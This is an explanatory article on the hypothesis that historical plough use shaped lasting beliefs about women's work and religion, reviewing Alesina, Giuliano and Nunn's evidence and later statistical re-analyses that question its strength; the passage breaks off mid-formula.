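# Agricultural technology and lasting change in moral and religious beliefs

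## The claim and how it can be tested

Farming technologies such as the plough, the herd and the irrigation canal changed how people worked and who held power over whom. Some economists, anthropologists and archaeologists argue that these technologies also changed what people believed about women, animals, authority and gods, and that the beliefs lasted after the tools fell out of use. A worldview is a connected set of beliefs about what is right, who deserves respect or obedience, and which gods or spirits exist and what they want.

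This research tries to explain large differences between countries in attitudes to women's work and in how many women work. Between 1999 and 2004 the World Values Survey, a series of national opinion polls, asked people whether they agreed that men have a stronger claim to work than women when jobs are scarce. In Iceland 3.6% agreed, and in Egypt 99.6% did. Female labour force participation, the percentage of working-age women who have or seek paid work, ranged from 16.1% in Pakistan to 90.5% in Burundi in 2000. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, start from these figures and trace part of the differences to whether people's ancestors farmed with a plough. More recently, Pew Research Center (2020) found that a median of 40% across the countries it surveyed would give men the stronger claim to scarce jobs, while 56% would not.

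### From soil to belief

The argument is a causal chain that begins with the environment. Soil, slope, rainfall and temperature determine which crops are profitable, and therefore which technology is worth having. The technology changes who does which task, who controls the harvest and who gives orders. People who grow up under that arrangement come to think it proper, and it becomes a norm. Parents, priests, schools and lawmakers then pass the norm to later generations, including people who have never used the technology.

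The Danish economist Ester Boserup proposed the best-known version of this claim in 1970. She argued that the plough moved farm work to men and so led people to believe that women belong at home. The historian Karl Wittfogel similarly argued that large irrigation canals needed central direction, which accustomed people to despots.

Any link in the chain can fail while the others hold. Farmers on ideal plough land may never adopt a plough. A tool may change who works in the fields without changing opinions of those workers, or opinions may change but revert within a generation of the tool's disappearance. Good evidence for one link is therefore weak evidence for the next. A correlation between historical plough use and modern survey answers does not show what happened in between, and several quite different sequences of events would produce it.

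### What counts as a change in belief

Evidence about a worldview takes four main forms. People state their beliefs, to pollsters or in writing. They perform rituals, such as making offerings before sowing. They make laws, for instance about who inherits a field. And they behave in ways that seem to follow from a belief, as when women stay out of paid work.

Statements are the most direct evidence of belief, but the results depend on the question asked and on how researchers count the answers. Alesina and colleagues' figure for Egypt, 99.6% agreement, leaves out everyone who answered "neither" or "don't know". The International Household Survey Network's catalogue entry, *World Values Survey 2001, Wave 4* (IHSN, 2021), lists 2,688 people who agreed, 300 who chose "neither" and 12 who disagreed, so 89.6% of the whole sample agreed. The gap with Iceland is enormous by either calculation.

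Later Egyptian surveys offered five answers instead of three. In 2018, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), 67.4% agreed strongly and another 22% agreed. In 2023, according to the Economic Research Forum's *Labor Market Panel Survey, ELMPS 2023* (2024), 37.9% agreed strongly and another 47.2% agreed. With the undecided left out as before, about 94% agreed in 2018 and 93% in 2023. These figures are unweighted and come from differently designed surveys, so the small decline since 2001 may mean little.

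Egypt's position on the scale depends on the survey question. Pew Research Center (2010) found that 61% of Egyptians thought women should be able to work outside the home, yet 75% thought men should have priority for jobs when they are scarce. Many people evidently held both views. A study that used only the first question would place Egypt much nearer the middle of the scale.

Researchers often have no suitable statements of belief, so they measure behaviour or institutions instead. Alesina and colleagues use polls, but they compare countries by women's labour force participation, the share of firms with a female owner and the share of parliamentary seats held by women. All of these have many causes. A woman may have no paid job because she or her husband thinks it would be improper for her to have one, because a law bars her or because nobody nearby is hiring. Only the first of these reasons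 is a belief about women. Women's share of parliamentary seats can rise within one election if a country introduces a quota.

Institutions are also hard to interpret as evidence of belief. A law may express what most people thought when it passed, or only what a conqueror wanted, and it can stay in force when hardly anyone still believes in it. If an irrigation system left behind a powerful state that people still obey, the institution has lasted, but we would need separate evidence to show that people think obedience is right.

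In this literature, "durable" means that a past practice is statistically linked to beliefs or behaviour generations later, after the practice has faded. The link concerns differences between groups, so it can persist even when beliefs or behaviour change greatly within them. For example, labour force participation among American women aged 35 to 44 rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970, according to figures that Alesina and colleagues take from the economic historian Claudia Goldin. A country can change that much and still have lower participation than countries with a different farming past.

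For most societies, the data in the plough study also connect the present only with the last century or two, although people were ploughing in Mesopotamia some six thousand years ago. *Persistence*, a critical review of seven econometric papers, dates the exposure in the study to 1800–1950 and the outcome to 2000.

### The Ethnographic Atlas and its limits

The span is short because the main source for past practice, the Ethnographic Atlas, mostly describes societies in recent periods. The American anthropologist George Peter Murdock built it by converting written descriptions of 1,265 pre-industrial societies into numerical codes. (The current digital edition, Murdock, Textor and colleagues' *Society set Murdock et al. 1999 'Ethnographic Atlas'* (2024), has 1,291.) The codes refer to the earliest period for which a satisfactory description exists. By Alesina and colleagues' count, 876 of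 the descriptions date from 1900 to 1950, 310 from the nineteenth century, and only 39 from before 1800. African societies are the most numerous and European ones are scarce, partly because researchers regarded the study of Europe as history rather than ethnography.

The plough has three codes. Of 1,156 societies with information, 997 had no plough, 141 had one before European contact and 18 adopted it afterwards. Alesina and colleagues count the last two groups together as plough users. To connect them with living people, they matched 7,612 present-day languages to the societies in the Atlas and combined a map of languages with a map of population. A country's score is then the sum, over all its ethnic groups, of

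(N_e / N) × I_e

where N_e is the number of people in group e, N is the country's population, and I_e is 1 if the group's ancestors used the plough and 0 if they did not. A country where 70% of people speak languages matched to ploughing ancestors scores 0.7. Language stands in for descent throughout, which is reasonable in many places and poor where a population has switched languages.

For more detailed questions, researchers use a subset of 186 societies. In *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, Murdock and White (1969) chose well-described societies from separate cultural areas to limit Galton's problem, which is that societies inherit and borrow traits from one another and so are not independent cases. They also tied each society to one locality and one date, since two customs recorded a century apart may never have coexisted. The Babylonians are dated to 1750 BC and the Romans to AD 110,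 but 143 of the 186 dates fall between 1851 and 1950, including 1950 for the Egyptians. Murdock and White left out the English, French, Germans, Spaniards and other colonising peoples of Europe, reasoning that their influence already shows in the societies they ruled.

A code for one community at one date is precise about place, but it may not hold for the wider society. Murdock and Morrow (1970) gave this warning in *Subsistence Economy and Supportive Practices*, with the Chinese, Egyptians and Russians among their examples.

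The coding also leaves out a lot. The Atlas grades farm work on a relative scale from men only to women only, so the code would stay the same if both sexes halved their hours. It does not separate ploughing from weeding or harvesting, though the 186-society sample does. It also doesn't record what anyone thought about who did the work. *Data Collection Methodology* describes one attempt to improve on this. Researchers began with 412 sub-Saharan groups from the Atlas, looked for further written sources, added surveys and assembled data on traditional gender roles for 322 groups.

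The worst omission is the date of adoption. Unless a society adopted the plough after European contact, the Atlas does not indicate when it did so. A society that had ploughed for three thousand years gets the same code as one that had ploughed for two hundred. Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot test whether early adopters changed more, and can estimate only an average over all adopters. The missing date also weakens the causal argument, because nobody can look up whether the plough or the norm came first when neither is dated.

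Murdock and White assumed that a new element often takes generations to fit into a culture, a delay that the sociologist William Ogburn named "cultural lag". If so, data that describe each society at only one point in time mix societies that had long since adjusted to a technology with others that were still adjusting, and the codes do not distinguish them.

Some anthropologists distrust comparative coding of this kind. Edmund Leach dismissed it in 1964 as "tabulated nonsense", and critics point out that each entry depends on a few observers, typically male and European. In *Tabulated nonsense*, Bahrami-Rad, Becker and Henrich (2021) tested the Atlas by comparing its codes for twelve characteristics with modern household survey data on about 790,000 descendants of 317 of the societies. The associations were all positive, even for things an outsider would struggle to observe, such as how long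 couples abstain from sex after a birth. However, they were often small, and those for reliance on agriculture and length of breastfeeding were indistinguishable from zero.

This is decent evidence that the Atlas is more than noise. It is weaker evidence for the Atlas's data on farming technology, because neither plough use nor the division of farm work was among the twelve characteristics. The test also depends on customs having persisted, since a mismatch between descendants and the Atlas's code could mean either that the ethnographer erred or that the custom changed.

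### Telling cause from association

Even if the codes are right and the descendants of ploughing societies do hold different views, ploughing may not have contributed to the difference.

A confounder is a third factor that affects both the technology and the belief, and so makes them look causally linked. For example, early states might have both spread the plough and enforced laws that favoured men. Researchers usually address confounders with regression, a statistical method that compares places with and without the technology while adjusting for measured differences between them, such as income or climate. Regression cannot adjust for unmeasured differences. It also does not automatically account for spatial correlation, the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other, which can make unrelated variables look strongly linked. Adjusting for more factors can even make the estimate less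 accurate. If the plough changed religion, and religion changed views of women, then comparing only countries of the same religion hides the part of the plough's effect that came through religion.

Reverse causation is the possibility that the belief came first and led people to adopt the technology. For example, men who already wanted their wives at home may have been readier to take up a tool that needed male strength. Modern Egyptians cannot have caused ancient ploughing, but ancient attitudes could have encouraged ploughing and also been passed down to modern Egyptians independently of the plough. *Persistence* is therefore too quick to rule out reverse causation for all seven papers it reviews on the grounds that the past comes before the present. Alesina and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and it is one of their reasons for going beyond simple comparisons.

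One way to do so is with an instrumental variable, a factor such as soil or climate that changes whether people adopted a technology and that researchers assume affects beliefs in no other way. For example, ploughing is more useful on land that suits wheat and barley than on land that suits sorghum and millet, and farmers' opinions about women did not determine which crops the land suited. Researchers first use the land's suitability for these crops to predict which societies ploughed, then test whether this predicted plough use is associated with different beliefs today.

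The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the instrument affects beliefs only through the technology. It would fail if, for instance, wheat land also attracted tax-collecting states that changed family law for reasons unconnected with the plough. Researchers can test statistically whether land predicts ploughing, but they mostly have to rely on judgement to decide whether land affected beliefs by some other route. Alesina and colleagues themselves say the assumption cannot be taken for granted.

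In a natural experiment, circumstances assign people to a technology almost at random. For example, a government would create one by settling refugees by lottery, some on irrigated land and others on dry land. Clean cases are rare and often local. Cantoni and Yuchtman (2020), in *Historical Natural Experiments*, note that researchers want them for different purposes: historians to understand a particular setting, many economists to test a theory wherever a clean event can be found, and economists of growth and development to link past variation to present outcomes. Most persistence studies have the last of these aims, which requires the strongest evidence because a lot can happen between the assignment and the opinion poll.

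None of these designs separates the effect of beliefs from the effect of surroundings. A woman in a country with a history of ploughing may stay at home because of what she believes, or because of the laws and employers around her. The children-of-immigrants comparison addresses this by looking at people born in the same country to parents from different ones. Two women raised in Chicago, one with parents from a society that farmed with ploughs and the other with parents from one that used hoes, face much the same laws and labour market. A consistent difference between many such women therefore suggests that they inherited something from their parents.

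The design has weaknesses. Emigrants are not a random sample of the people they leave behind, and immigrants who settle near one another may recreate some of their home country's informal rules. As *Persistence* notes, the comparison also cannot distinguish what parents teach from what they pass on genetically. And it tests only whether beliefs persist, because a family can take a belief abroad whatever first produced it.

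## The plough and the place of women

In *Woman's role in economic development*, Ester Boserup contrasted shifting cultivation with plough farming. Shifting cultivators clear a plot, work it with hoes and digging sticks, and later move to another. They need little equipment but a lot of labour, much of it done by women. Plough farmers usually need an animal to pull the plough.

Ploughing takes upper-body strength, a strong grip and bursts of power, whether the farmer pulls the plough or controls the animal that does. Hoeing is also hard work but depends less on these, so a family that switches to the plough gains more by sending a man to the field rather than a woman. This matters because preparing the soil takes about a third of all farming time.

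The plough also removes work that women used to do, because ploughed fields need less weeding, typically a job for women and children. Ploughing is also hard to combine with child care, which women do almost everywhere. A mother can stop hoeing when a child cries and start again later, but she can't easily stop ploughing halfway down a furrow. A toddler near an ox is also in danger.

So men came to work in the fields and women in the house, and people came to see this arrangement as natural. Alesina and colleagues explain this view by treating beliefs as rules of thumb. Deciding each time who should do a task takes time and effort, so people follow a general rule instead. In a ploughing village, the rule that women belong at home served households well enough to spread. Their descendants then applied it to factories, offices and parliaments, even though work there does not involve handling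 a plough.

The hypothesis is about where women work. It does not address whether women in ploughing societies worked longer hours, or had better or worse lives, than women who farmed with hoes.

### Veils, goddesses and priests

Boserup extended the argument to religious custom in a section of her book titled "the plough, the veil and the labourer". She argued that many women in ploughing villages had no farm work. Some of them lived in seclusion, did only domestic tasks and wore a veil when they went out. She called veiling "a phenomenon associated with plough culture" and thought it more or less unknown where women did most of the farming.

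The historian Fernand Braudel made a bolder claim about Mesopotamia, which Alesina and colleagues quote in the 2011 version of their study. Before the plough, Braudel wrote, women ran the fields and gardens while men hunted and, later, herded. In his account, men then took over the plough, "which they alone were allowed to use", and people turned from mother goddesses and fertility cults led by priestesses to the male gods and priests of Sumer and Babylon.

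There is very little evidence for either claim. Alesina and colleagues have no data on veils, the sex of gods or who served as priests. A household can seclude women only if it can manage without their labour outside the home, so wealth could explain some of the pattern that Boserup noticed. People in Mesopotamia were ploughing centuries before anyone could write, so nobody recorded what they had believed before the plough, but farmers in southern Africa took up the ox-plough late enough for observers to describe what followed. Braudel himself wrote only that "it might seem" that society would become patriarchal at a stroke.

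Braudel's account also raises a problem for the argument from strength. A rule that only men may plough is already a norm about gender. If people had such a rule from the start, physical strength alone did not determine who ploughed.

### Women's share of farm work

Alesina and colleagues found that women did a smaller share of the farm work in societies that ploughed. They used data on 660 societies from the Ethnographic Atlas, scoring women's share from 1 (men only) to 5 (women only). The average was 3. Ploughing societies scored 0.88 lower than other societies with similar climate, farmland, livestock, settlements and political organisation. That is nearly a full step on the scale, such as from equal shares to men doing appreciably more.

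Among the 186 well-described societies in the sample, women's share in those that ploughed was 1.18 points lower for soil preparation, 1.29 for planting, 1.19 for tending crops, 0.95 for harvesting and 0.43 for clearing land. Ploughing takes strength, which can explain the difference in soil preparation, and it reduces weeding, which can explain the difference in crop tending. Neither explains much of the difference in planting or harvesting. The demands of child care might explain it, but so might an older norm that kept women out of the fields. With one observation per society, there is no way to tell which.

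Outside farming, ploughing made little measurable difference to how men and women divided cooking, milking, trading and other tasks, except that women did less of the burden-carrying in ploughing societies. This fits Boserup's picture of women withdrawing from work outside the home, though for some tasks there were only about fifty societies to compare.

### Countries with ploughing ancestors

To link historical plough use to the present, Alesina and colleagues use each country's plough score, the share of its people whose ancestors ploughed. In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, six million speak languages matched to ploughing societies, three million to hoe farmers, and one million to herders without ploughs. The country's score is (0.6 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.6. Hoe farmers, herders and foragers all count as zero, although their ways of life have little in common.

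The next step is a regression of this form:

women's participation = a + b × (plough score) + controls + error

The coefficient b is the expected difference between a country where everyone's ancestors ploughed and one where nobody's did, controlling for the same historical characteristics as before and present-day income. Across 165 countries, b was −12.4 percentage points for female labour force participation in 2000, with a margin of error from roughly −7 to −18. The invented country, with its score of 0.6, should therefore have a rate about 7.4 points lower than a similar country without ploughing ancestors.

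This gap is substantial, but most of the variation between countries remains unexplained. Adding the plough score to the controls raised the share of variation explained from 34% to 40%.

The expected share of firms with a female owner was also 15.2 points lower in countries with ploughing ancestors, and women's expected share of parliamentary seats was 4.8 points lower. The result for parliaments depends on adjusting for income, because countries with ploughing ancestors tend to be richer, and richer countries elect more women. Without any adjustment, countries with ploughing ancestors had slightly more women in parliament, though the difference could have been due to chance.

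Alesina and colleagues then tested whether other factors could explain the labour force result. They adjusted for inheritance rules and family structure, because Friedrich Engels had blamed private property for women's subordination. They also adjusted for war, communism, European descent, oil production and the balance of industries in each economy. With these adjustments, the estimate stayed between 9.2 and 14.6 points. It also changed little when they left out Europe and the countries that Europeans settled, and then sub-Saharan Africa.

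Adjusting for the shares of Catholics, Protestants, other Christians, Muslims and Hindus in each country shrank the gap from 12.4 to 9.9 points, or by a fifth. If the plough helped to shape religious teaching about women, as Boserup and Braudel supposed, that 2.5-point reduction may be part of the plough's effect. But those religions could also have spread to ploughing regions for unrelated reasons and changed attitudes there on their own, in which case the smaller estimate would be better. The number of Muslims or Catholics in a modern country cannot explain why ancient people worshipped goddesses.

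### Comparisons within countries

Because countries differ in many ways, Alesina and colleagues also looked for differences within them. They first used the World Values Survey, scoring each respondent's district by the share of its people whose ancestors used the plough. Across countries, people in districts where everyone had such ancestors were 19 percentage points more likely than people in districts where no one did to agree that men have a stronger claim to scarce jobs. Within countries, the gap was 10 points, which was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

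The same surveys show no such pattern for women's employment. Across countries, women in districts whose people descended from plough users were almost 18 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force, but within countries the difference was only 0.2 points. Alesina and colleagues suspect that the measure is at fault, because a woman's district is a poor guide to her own ancestry. That's plausible, and about half the countries also had no internal variation in ploughing.

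Censuses avoid the problem because they record each woman's ethnic group. Alesina and colleagues found suitable censuses for eight countries, covering 4.5 million women, and compared women of different ethnic groups living in the same district. On average, women whose ancestors ploughed were 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. The gap was 10 points in Nepal, about 8 in Malaysia and Uganda, 7 in Chile, 6 in Cambodia and 3.5 in Bolivia. The researchers found no reliable difference in Mongolia or the Philippines.

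Mongolia's result fits the theory. Mongolian groups that had the plough lived mostly from their animals and got only 6–15% of their food from farming, compared with at least 46% for the groups in the other seven countries. Because few of their people farmed, the plough could hardly have reorganised work in these groups. Alesina and colleagues have no comparable explanation for the Philippines. They note that it ranks unusually high for gender equality, but that is the result that needs explaining.

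The census comparison also has a weakness, because most of its estimates compare a large majority with small minorities, who may differ from it in much more than how their ancestors farmed. About 99% of the Cambodian women in the data had ploughing ancestors, as did 97% of the Nepalese and 96% of the Chileans, while in Uganda only 6.5% did. The Chilean data included only five ethnic groups.

Women in the same district live under the same laws and choose from much the same employers. If the plough changed laws and employers too, that could explain why the gap is 4 points within districts but 12 points between countries. Another possible explanation is that much of the difference between countries had nothing to do with the plough.

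### Wheat land and millet land

None of these comparisons rules out reverse causation. To deal with it, Alesina and colleagues used land's suitability for different crops as an instrumental variable, relying on a distinction that the economist Frederic Pryor had drawn.

In 1985 Pryor divided crops by how much they gain from ploughing. Wheat, barley, rye, teff and wet rice are "plough-positive". These crops need a lot of land prepared in a short time, and tend to grow on flat, deep soil that a plough can cut. Maize, sorghum, millet, root crops and tree crops are "plough-negative". They have longer growing seasons, tend to yield more calories per acre, and can grow on thin, sloping or rocky ground where a plough is useless.

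Alesina and colleagues narrowed the comparison to six cereals: wheat, barley and rye in one group, and sorghum, foxtail millet and pearl millet in the other. People had long grown all six in the Old World, made similar foods from them and got similar yields, so neither group could support a much denser population than the other. For each society, the researchers calculated what fraction of the farmland within 200 kilometres suited each group. They used climate and soil data rather than planting records, because people choose what to plant.

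A country whose ancestral farmland was all suited to plough-positive cereals, such as wheat, had a plough score about 0.74 higher than one where none of it was. For plough-negative cereals, the difference was 0.12, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using both measures of land suitability as instrumental variables, Alesina and colleagues estimated that the plough lowered female labour force participation by 21.6 percentage points, or by 25.0 when they compared only countries on the same continent.

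These estimates are about twice as large as the original 12.4. Alesina and colleagues suggest that the simple comparison understates the effect. More advanced societies were more likely to adopt the plough, and their descendants are richer today. They think this wealth raises women's employment and so partly hides the plough's negative effect on it.

A less flattering explanation is that land type may also affect women's work in ways unrelated to the plough. If both kinds of land influenced women's work only through the plough, both should imply the same effect. A standard statistical test rejects this for labour force participation, though not for firm ownership or seats in parliament. In the published coefficients, land suited to wheat, barley and rye lowered participation by 10.6 points and raised the plough score by 0.74, which implies that ploughing changed participation by about −14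 points. Land suited to millet and sorghum raised participation by 18.9 points but barely changed the plough score. Ploughing would have to increase women's participation by about 159 points to explain that rise, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

Millet and sorghum land almost certainly affects women's work in some way other than through the plough, which breaks the exclusion restriction. Jha and Sarangi (2025), in *Historical availability of arable land affects contemporaneous female labor and health outcomes*, argue that plentiful farmland needed every available worker and so brought women into the fields, whatever the tool. But Alesina and colleagues already adjust for the total amount of farmland, as well as for slope, soil depth, temperature and rainfall, so the cause must be something else. Until someone identifies it, the estimates of 22 to 25 points deserve much less weight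 than the estimate of 14 points from wheat land alone, which is close to the simple comparison. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) is one of several re-analyses of the 2013 results.

### Children of immigrants

Alesina and colleagues first compared US-born daughters of immigrants, using surveys from 1994 to 2011. They compared women of similar age and education in the same state, and adjusted for the income of the parents' home country.

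Women whose fathers came from countries with a history of ploughing were 4.4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. The gap was 4.3 points when measured by the mother's country and 6.2 when both parents came from the same country. Among married women it was larger, between 9 and 14 points. Wives whose husbands' parents came from countries with a history of ploughing were also 4.5 to 6.5 points less likely to be in the labour force. Couples may be acting on the husband's beliefs as well as the wife's. But this comparison did not adjust for the wife's own ancestry, so some of the gap may reflect her background if the two came from similar families.

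European surveys from 2004 to 2011 asked about beliefs directly. Children of immigrants from countries whose people descend from plough users were 7 to 9 points more likely to agree that men have a stronger claim to scarce jobs. This is the study's best evidence that people inherited an attitude and not just circumstances, but it is somewhat fragile because the estimate falls by about half without the adjustment for income in the country of origin.

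In both places the gap is around 35–50% as large as the gap between countries. Alesina and colleagues take this as a rough estimate of how much of the plough's effect comes through inherited beliefs, and attribute the rest to laws, policies and markets. The estimate could be too low, since children of immigrants also absorb the norms of the country they grow up in, or too high, if families with traditional views cluster in the same neighbourhoods and enforce those views on one another. It also assumes that the plough caused the gap between countries.

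### Soil and daughters in India

Evidence from India on the early steps of the argument has fewer rival explanations. In *Soil Endowments, Female Labor Force Participation, and the Demographic Deficit of Women* (2014), the economist Eliana Carranza compared districts with different soil textures. Farmers can till loamy soil deeply, but not clay. Deep tillage reduces the need for transplanting, fertilising and weeding, which in India are mostly women's jobs. Farmers did not choose the texture of their local soil, and Carranza compared districts within the same state, which removes many differences in law and politics.

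In parts of India with loamier soil, women did less of the farm work and there were fewer girls relative to boys. *Soil endowments, production technologies and missing women in India*, India Water Portal's summary of Carranza's earlier working paper, reports that a share of loamy soil relative to clay 10 percentage points higher went with a 5.1% lower share of women among farm labourers and a 2.7% lower ratio of girls to boys under seven. In a district with 950 girls for every 1,000 boys, a 2.7% drop would leave about 924 girls.

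Carranza argues that where daughters can earn less, parents see them as a greater economic burden and look after them less well. The pattern barely changed between 1961 and 2001. In *Gender and mechanization*, Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan later used the same contrast in soils to study tractors, and also found that less weeding left women with less farm work.

These results support Boserup's account of how tillage changes the demand for women's labour, and they show that the consequences can be deadly. They don't show that a belief persists after people stop using the tool, because Indian farmers were still tilling this land and parents may have been responding to current wages. The effect was also much stronger in the patriarchal north than in the more egalitarian south. Similar soils evidently had different consequences depending on what people already thought of daughters, so soil alone cannot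 explain those attitudes.

Boserup also discussed northern India, arguing that where women did little farm work, families had to pay a dowry to marry off a daughter and so came to dread having one. Some families had once practised female infanticide. Later generations stopped, but they still gave boys more milk and more care when they were ill.

*Traditional agricultural practices and the sex ratio today* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2018) looked for the same pattern worldwide. After adjusting for income, fertility, infant mortality and the usual historical characteristics, it found that a ploughing ancestry was associated with 0.7 more boys per 100 girls at birth and 1.7 more at ages 5 to 14. The widening gap suggests that girls in these countries are more likely than boys to die in childhood. Unlike the Indian comparison, this one includes many countries where few people still farm, so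 present-day farm wages are a less likely explanation. But it has the same difficulties as other comparisons between countries.

### Why Europe is not a simple counterexample

Europeans have ploughed for thousands of years, and European countries are now among the more equal in the world. This seems to contradict the thesis.

Part of the answer is that Western countries rank lower than many people assume. Alesina and colleagues point out that in 2000 the United States ranked 50th of 156 countries for women's share of seats in the national legislature and 47th of 181 for female labour force participation. That is above average but unremarkable for such a rich country. Labour force participation is a questionable measure of equality, though, since Burundi's rate of 90.5% probably reflects poverty more than a belief that women should have careers.

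The thesis is about what a ploughing past adds to the other influences on women's work. Europe also industrialised early, grew rich and gave women the vote, and any of these could outweigh an inherited norm. Participation among American women aged 35 to 44 rose by 21 points between 1950 and 1970 alone, much more than the 12.4 points that Alesina and colleagues attribute to the plough. Refuting the thesis would require showing that Europe is as equal as a similarly rich region whose inhabitants' ancestors never ploughed, and no such region is close to Europe's size.

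A history of plough use may also affect how women's work changes as an economy grows. Women's participation in the labour force often falls at first as countries develop and then rises, tracing a U. Jha and Sarangi report that the economists Uberti and Douarin found this U only in countries whose ancestors used the plough. Europe would then be one such region, already well into the rising part of the U.

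Farming norms about women's work do not always carry over, even when an economy first industrialises. In the north-eastern United States in the early nineteenth century, farm work paid women poorly, so they did little of it and many went to work in the new factories. The economic historians Claudia Goldin and Kenneth Sokoloff documented this case, and Alesina and colleagues cite it as an exception to their rule.

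The thesis explains little about differences within Europe. Nearly all Europeans descend from ploughing societies, so nearly every country there has about the same score for ancestral plough use. The plough therefore doesn't explain why Danes and Italians disagree about working mothers.

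## Whether the plough finding survives re-analysis

Because nearly all European countries have the same plough score, they are also weak evidence for the thesis. Forty neighbouring countries that all ploughed, and that resemble one another in income, law and religion, are closer to one test of whether ploughing affects women's work than to forty. The same goes for the hoe-farming countries of central Africa. The usual significance test treats every country as a separate case, so it can make researchers far too confident.

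### Two unrelated maps

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, showed how badly this can mislead. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each two numbers, labelled "Historical Variable" and "Modern Outcome". They generated the two sets of numbers separately, so neither could have affected the other. Within each set, nearby towns got similar numbers, as in real data. They then ran an ordinary regression of one set on the other, and repeated the exercise many times.

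The t-statistic in such a regression is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Researchers usually call a result significant if t is above about 2, ignoring its sign, because that should happen only 5% of the time when there is no real effect. In the simulations, t passed that threshold in 38% of runs, and it was above 3 in 21% and above 4 in 8%. A researcher with data like these would need a t-statistic of 4.4 to keep false alarms down to 5%.

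Two variables that are each high across a few broad regions will sometimes be high in the same region by chance. Dozens of towns there then score high on both, and the regression treats each town as independent evidence, although there has been only one coincidence. By Conley and Kelly's figures, an average over the 250 towns was about as uncertain as an average over 12 unrelated ones.

The country-level plough estimate of −12.4 percentage points has a t-statistic of about 4.2. That would normally settle the matter for a random sample of people, but it is much weaker evidence for data from a map. Conley and Kelly did not design this simulation to match the plough data, so 4.4 is not the exact threshold for the plough estimate. The simulation also left out the trends found in real maps, such as incomes that rise with distance from the equator, and including them would have produced even more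 false positives.

This is a version of Galton's problem, named after the statistician Francis Galton. In the late 1880s, Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and Galton asked how many of those societies were independent. Shared ancestry makes the problem harder because it can link places that are far apart. Most Australians, for example, descend from European ploughing societies and live under laws of British origin, but adjusting for distance alone would treat Australia and Britain as independent cases.

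In a 2023 paper on the non-independence of nations, Scott Claessens, Thanos Kyritsis and Quentin Atkinson re-analysed twelve published correlations between countries, adjusting for geographical closeness and shared cultural ancestry. After this adjustment, half of the correlations were compatible with no association. They also found that few of the most-cited studies of this kind made any such adjustment, and that the most common adjustments still left too many false positives.

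### Invented ploughs

Conley and Kelly re-ran one leading regression from each of 30 persistence studies, including the plough study, and ran a placebo test on most of them. For the plough study, they measured how closely neighbouring countries' plough scores resemble each other, generated sets of artificial scores with the same degree of resemblance, and repeated the regression with each set. Shuffling the real scores among countries, a common way to make placebos, would have destroyed this geographical pattern, which can make unrelated variables look related. If many of the artificial sets predict women's work as well as the real scores do, the real result is weak evidence that the plough had a lasting effect.

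The fakes are also a check on the plough study's method. About 5% of them should be significant at the 5% level, but with the original method 30% were.

Conley and Kelly then adjusted for geography in two ways. One version added each country's distance from the equator and its World Bank region, such as Sub-Saharan Africa, which together account for 63% of the variation in plough scores. The other added a smooth surface fitted over latitude and longitude, which picks up any broad geographical pattern in women's work, whatever the cause. They also grouped the countries into three large blocks and estimated the uncertainty from differences between blocks, because distant blocks are more nearly independent than neighbouring countries.

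| Version of the plough regression | p-value | Placebo p-value | Fakes significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | under 0.001 | 0.03 | 30% |
| With region and distance from the equator | 0.045 | 0.085 | 10% |
| With smooth surface and large blocks | 0.18 | 0.18 | 5% |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no effect. The method in the last row works as it should, because only 5% of the fakes pass. But nearly one fake in five now gives a result as strong as the real plough scores do. Conley and Kelly also kept the real plough scores and replaced the figures for women's work with fake ones, and got a similar answer.

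The plough study was not unusual among the 30 studies. Most had reported p-values of around 0.001 or lower, but after the full adjustment only four of the 30 were significant at the 10% level, two of them at 5%. Kelly's earlier review of 25 studies, in *Understanding Persistence*, found that simple checks for geographical trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

Ploughing may still have had an effect. Conley and Kelly write of the lasting effects of history that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". They tested only one regression from each paper, and say that weakness in that regression need not extend to the paper's others.

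Another reason not to read too much into the plough's failure is that the smooth surface accounts for 74% of the variation in plough scores, so the test relies on the remaining quarter. If ploughing really did lower women's participation by 12 points, the effect would form a broad pattern on the map, because ploughs spread from neighbour to neighbour across Eurasia and North Africa. The adjustment would remove much of that effect along with the spurious patterns. A p-value of 0.18 is therefore unsurprising whether the thesis is true or false. It mainly shows that the country comparison is rather weak evidence, although it looked very strong.

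### What the soil can and cannot prove

An instrumental variable based on soil and climate does not solve this problem, because soil and climate are also geographically clustered. Wheat land lies mostly in the temperate zone and millet land in the dry tropics, and these regions differ in many ways besides ploughing.

Alesina and colleagues used two kinds of land as instruments, and the two give incompatible estimates of the plough's effect on labour force participation. An overidentification test, which checks whether such estimates agree, gives a p-value of 0.00 to two decimal places, so chance alone would very rarely produce a disagreement this large. Comparing only countries on the same continent does not remove the disagreement.

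The problem lies with land suited to millet and sorghum, which must be linked to women's work by some route other than the plough. Alesina and colleagues mention one difference between the crops themselves, which is that people in many countries now regard millet and sorghum as inferior to wheat and rice, for reasons nobody fully understands. They do not suggest that this explains the result.

This second route probably also explains why the combined estimate, at 21.6 points, was so much larger than the simple comparison. Land that suits wheat tends not to suit millet. The countries with the highest predicted plough use therefore also tend to lack whatever about millet land goes with more women working, and the calculation attributes the associated difference in women's work to the plough.

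The estimate from wheat land alone, about −14 points (−18 within continents), is more believable, but it relies on a single instrument, so it can't be checked against an estimate from another. If dry tropical land can affect women's work in some unknown way, temperate wheat land might too.

The study's other outcomes pass the test, with p-values of 0.41 for firm ownership and 0.72 for seats in parliament. This is only weak reassurance, because the estimates for millet land are so imprecise for these outcomes (6 points for firm ownership, with a standard error of 10) that the test could hardly have detected a disagreement.

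### Five outcomes and one adjustment for income

Jaime Sevilla's review, *Persistence*, raises different doubts. Sevilla downloaded the plough study's data and re-ran the main analyses, first allowing for the number of things that the researchers had tested. The study has five outcomes: women's participation, firm ownership, seats in parliament and two survey questions. If ploughing affected none of them, five independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. The correction is

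adjusted p = 1 − (1 − p)^5

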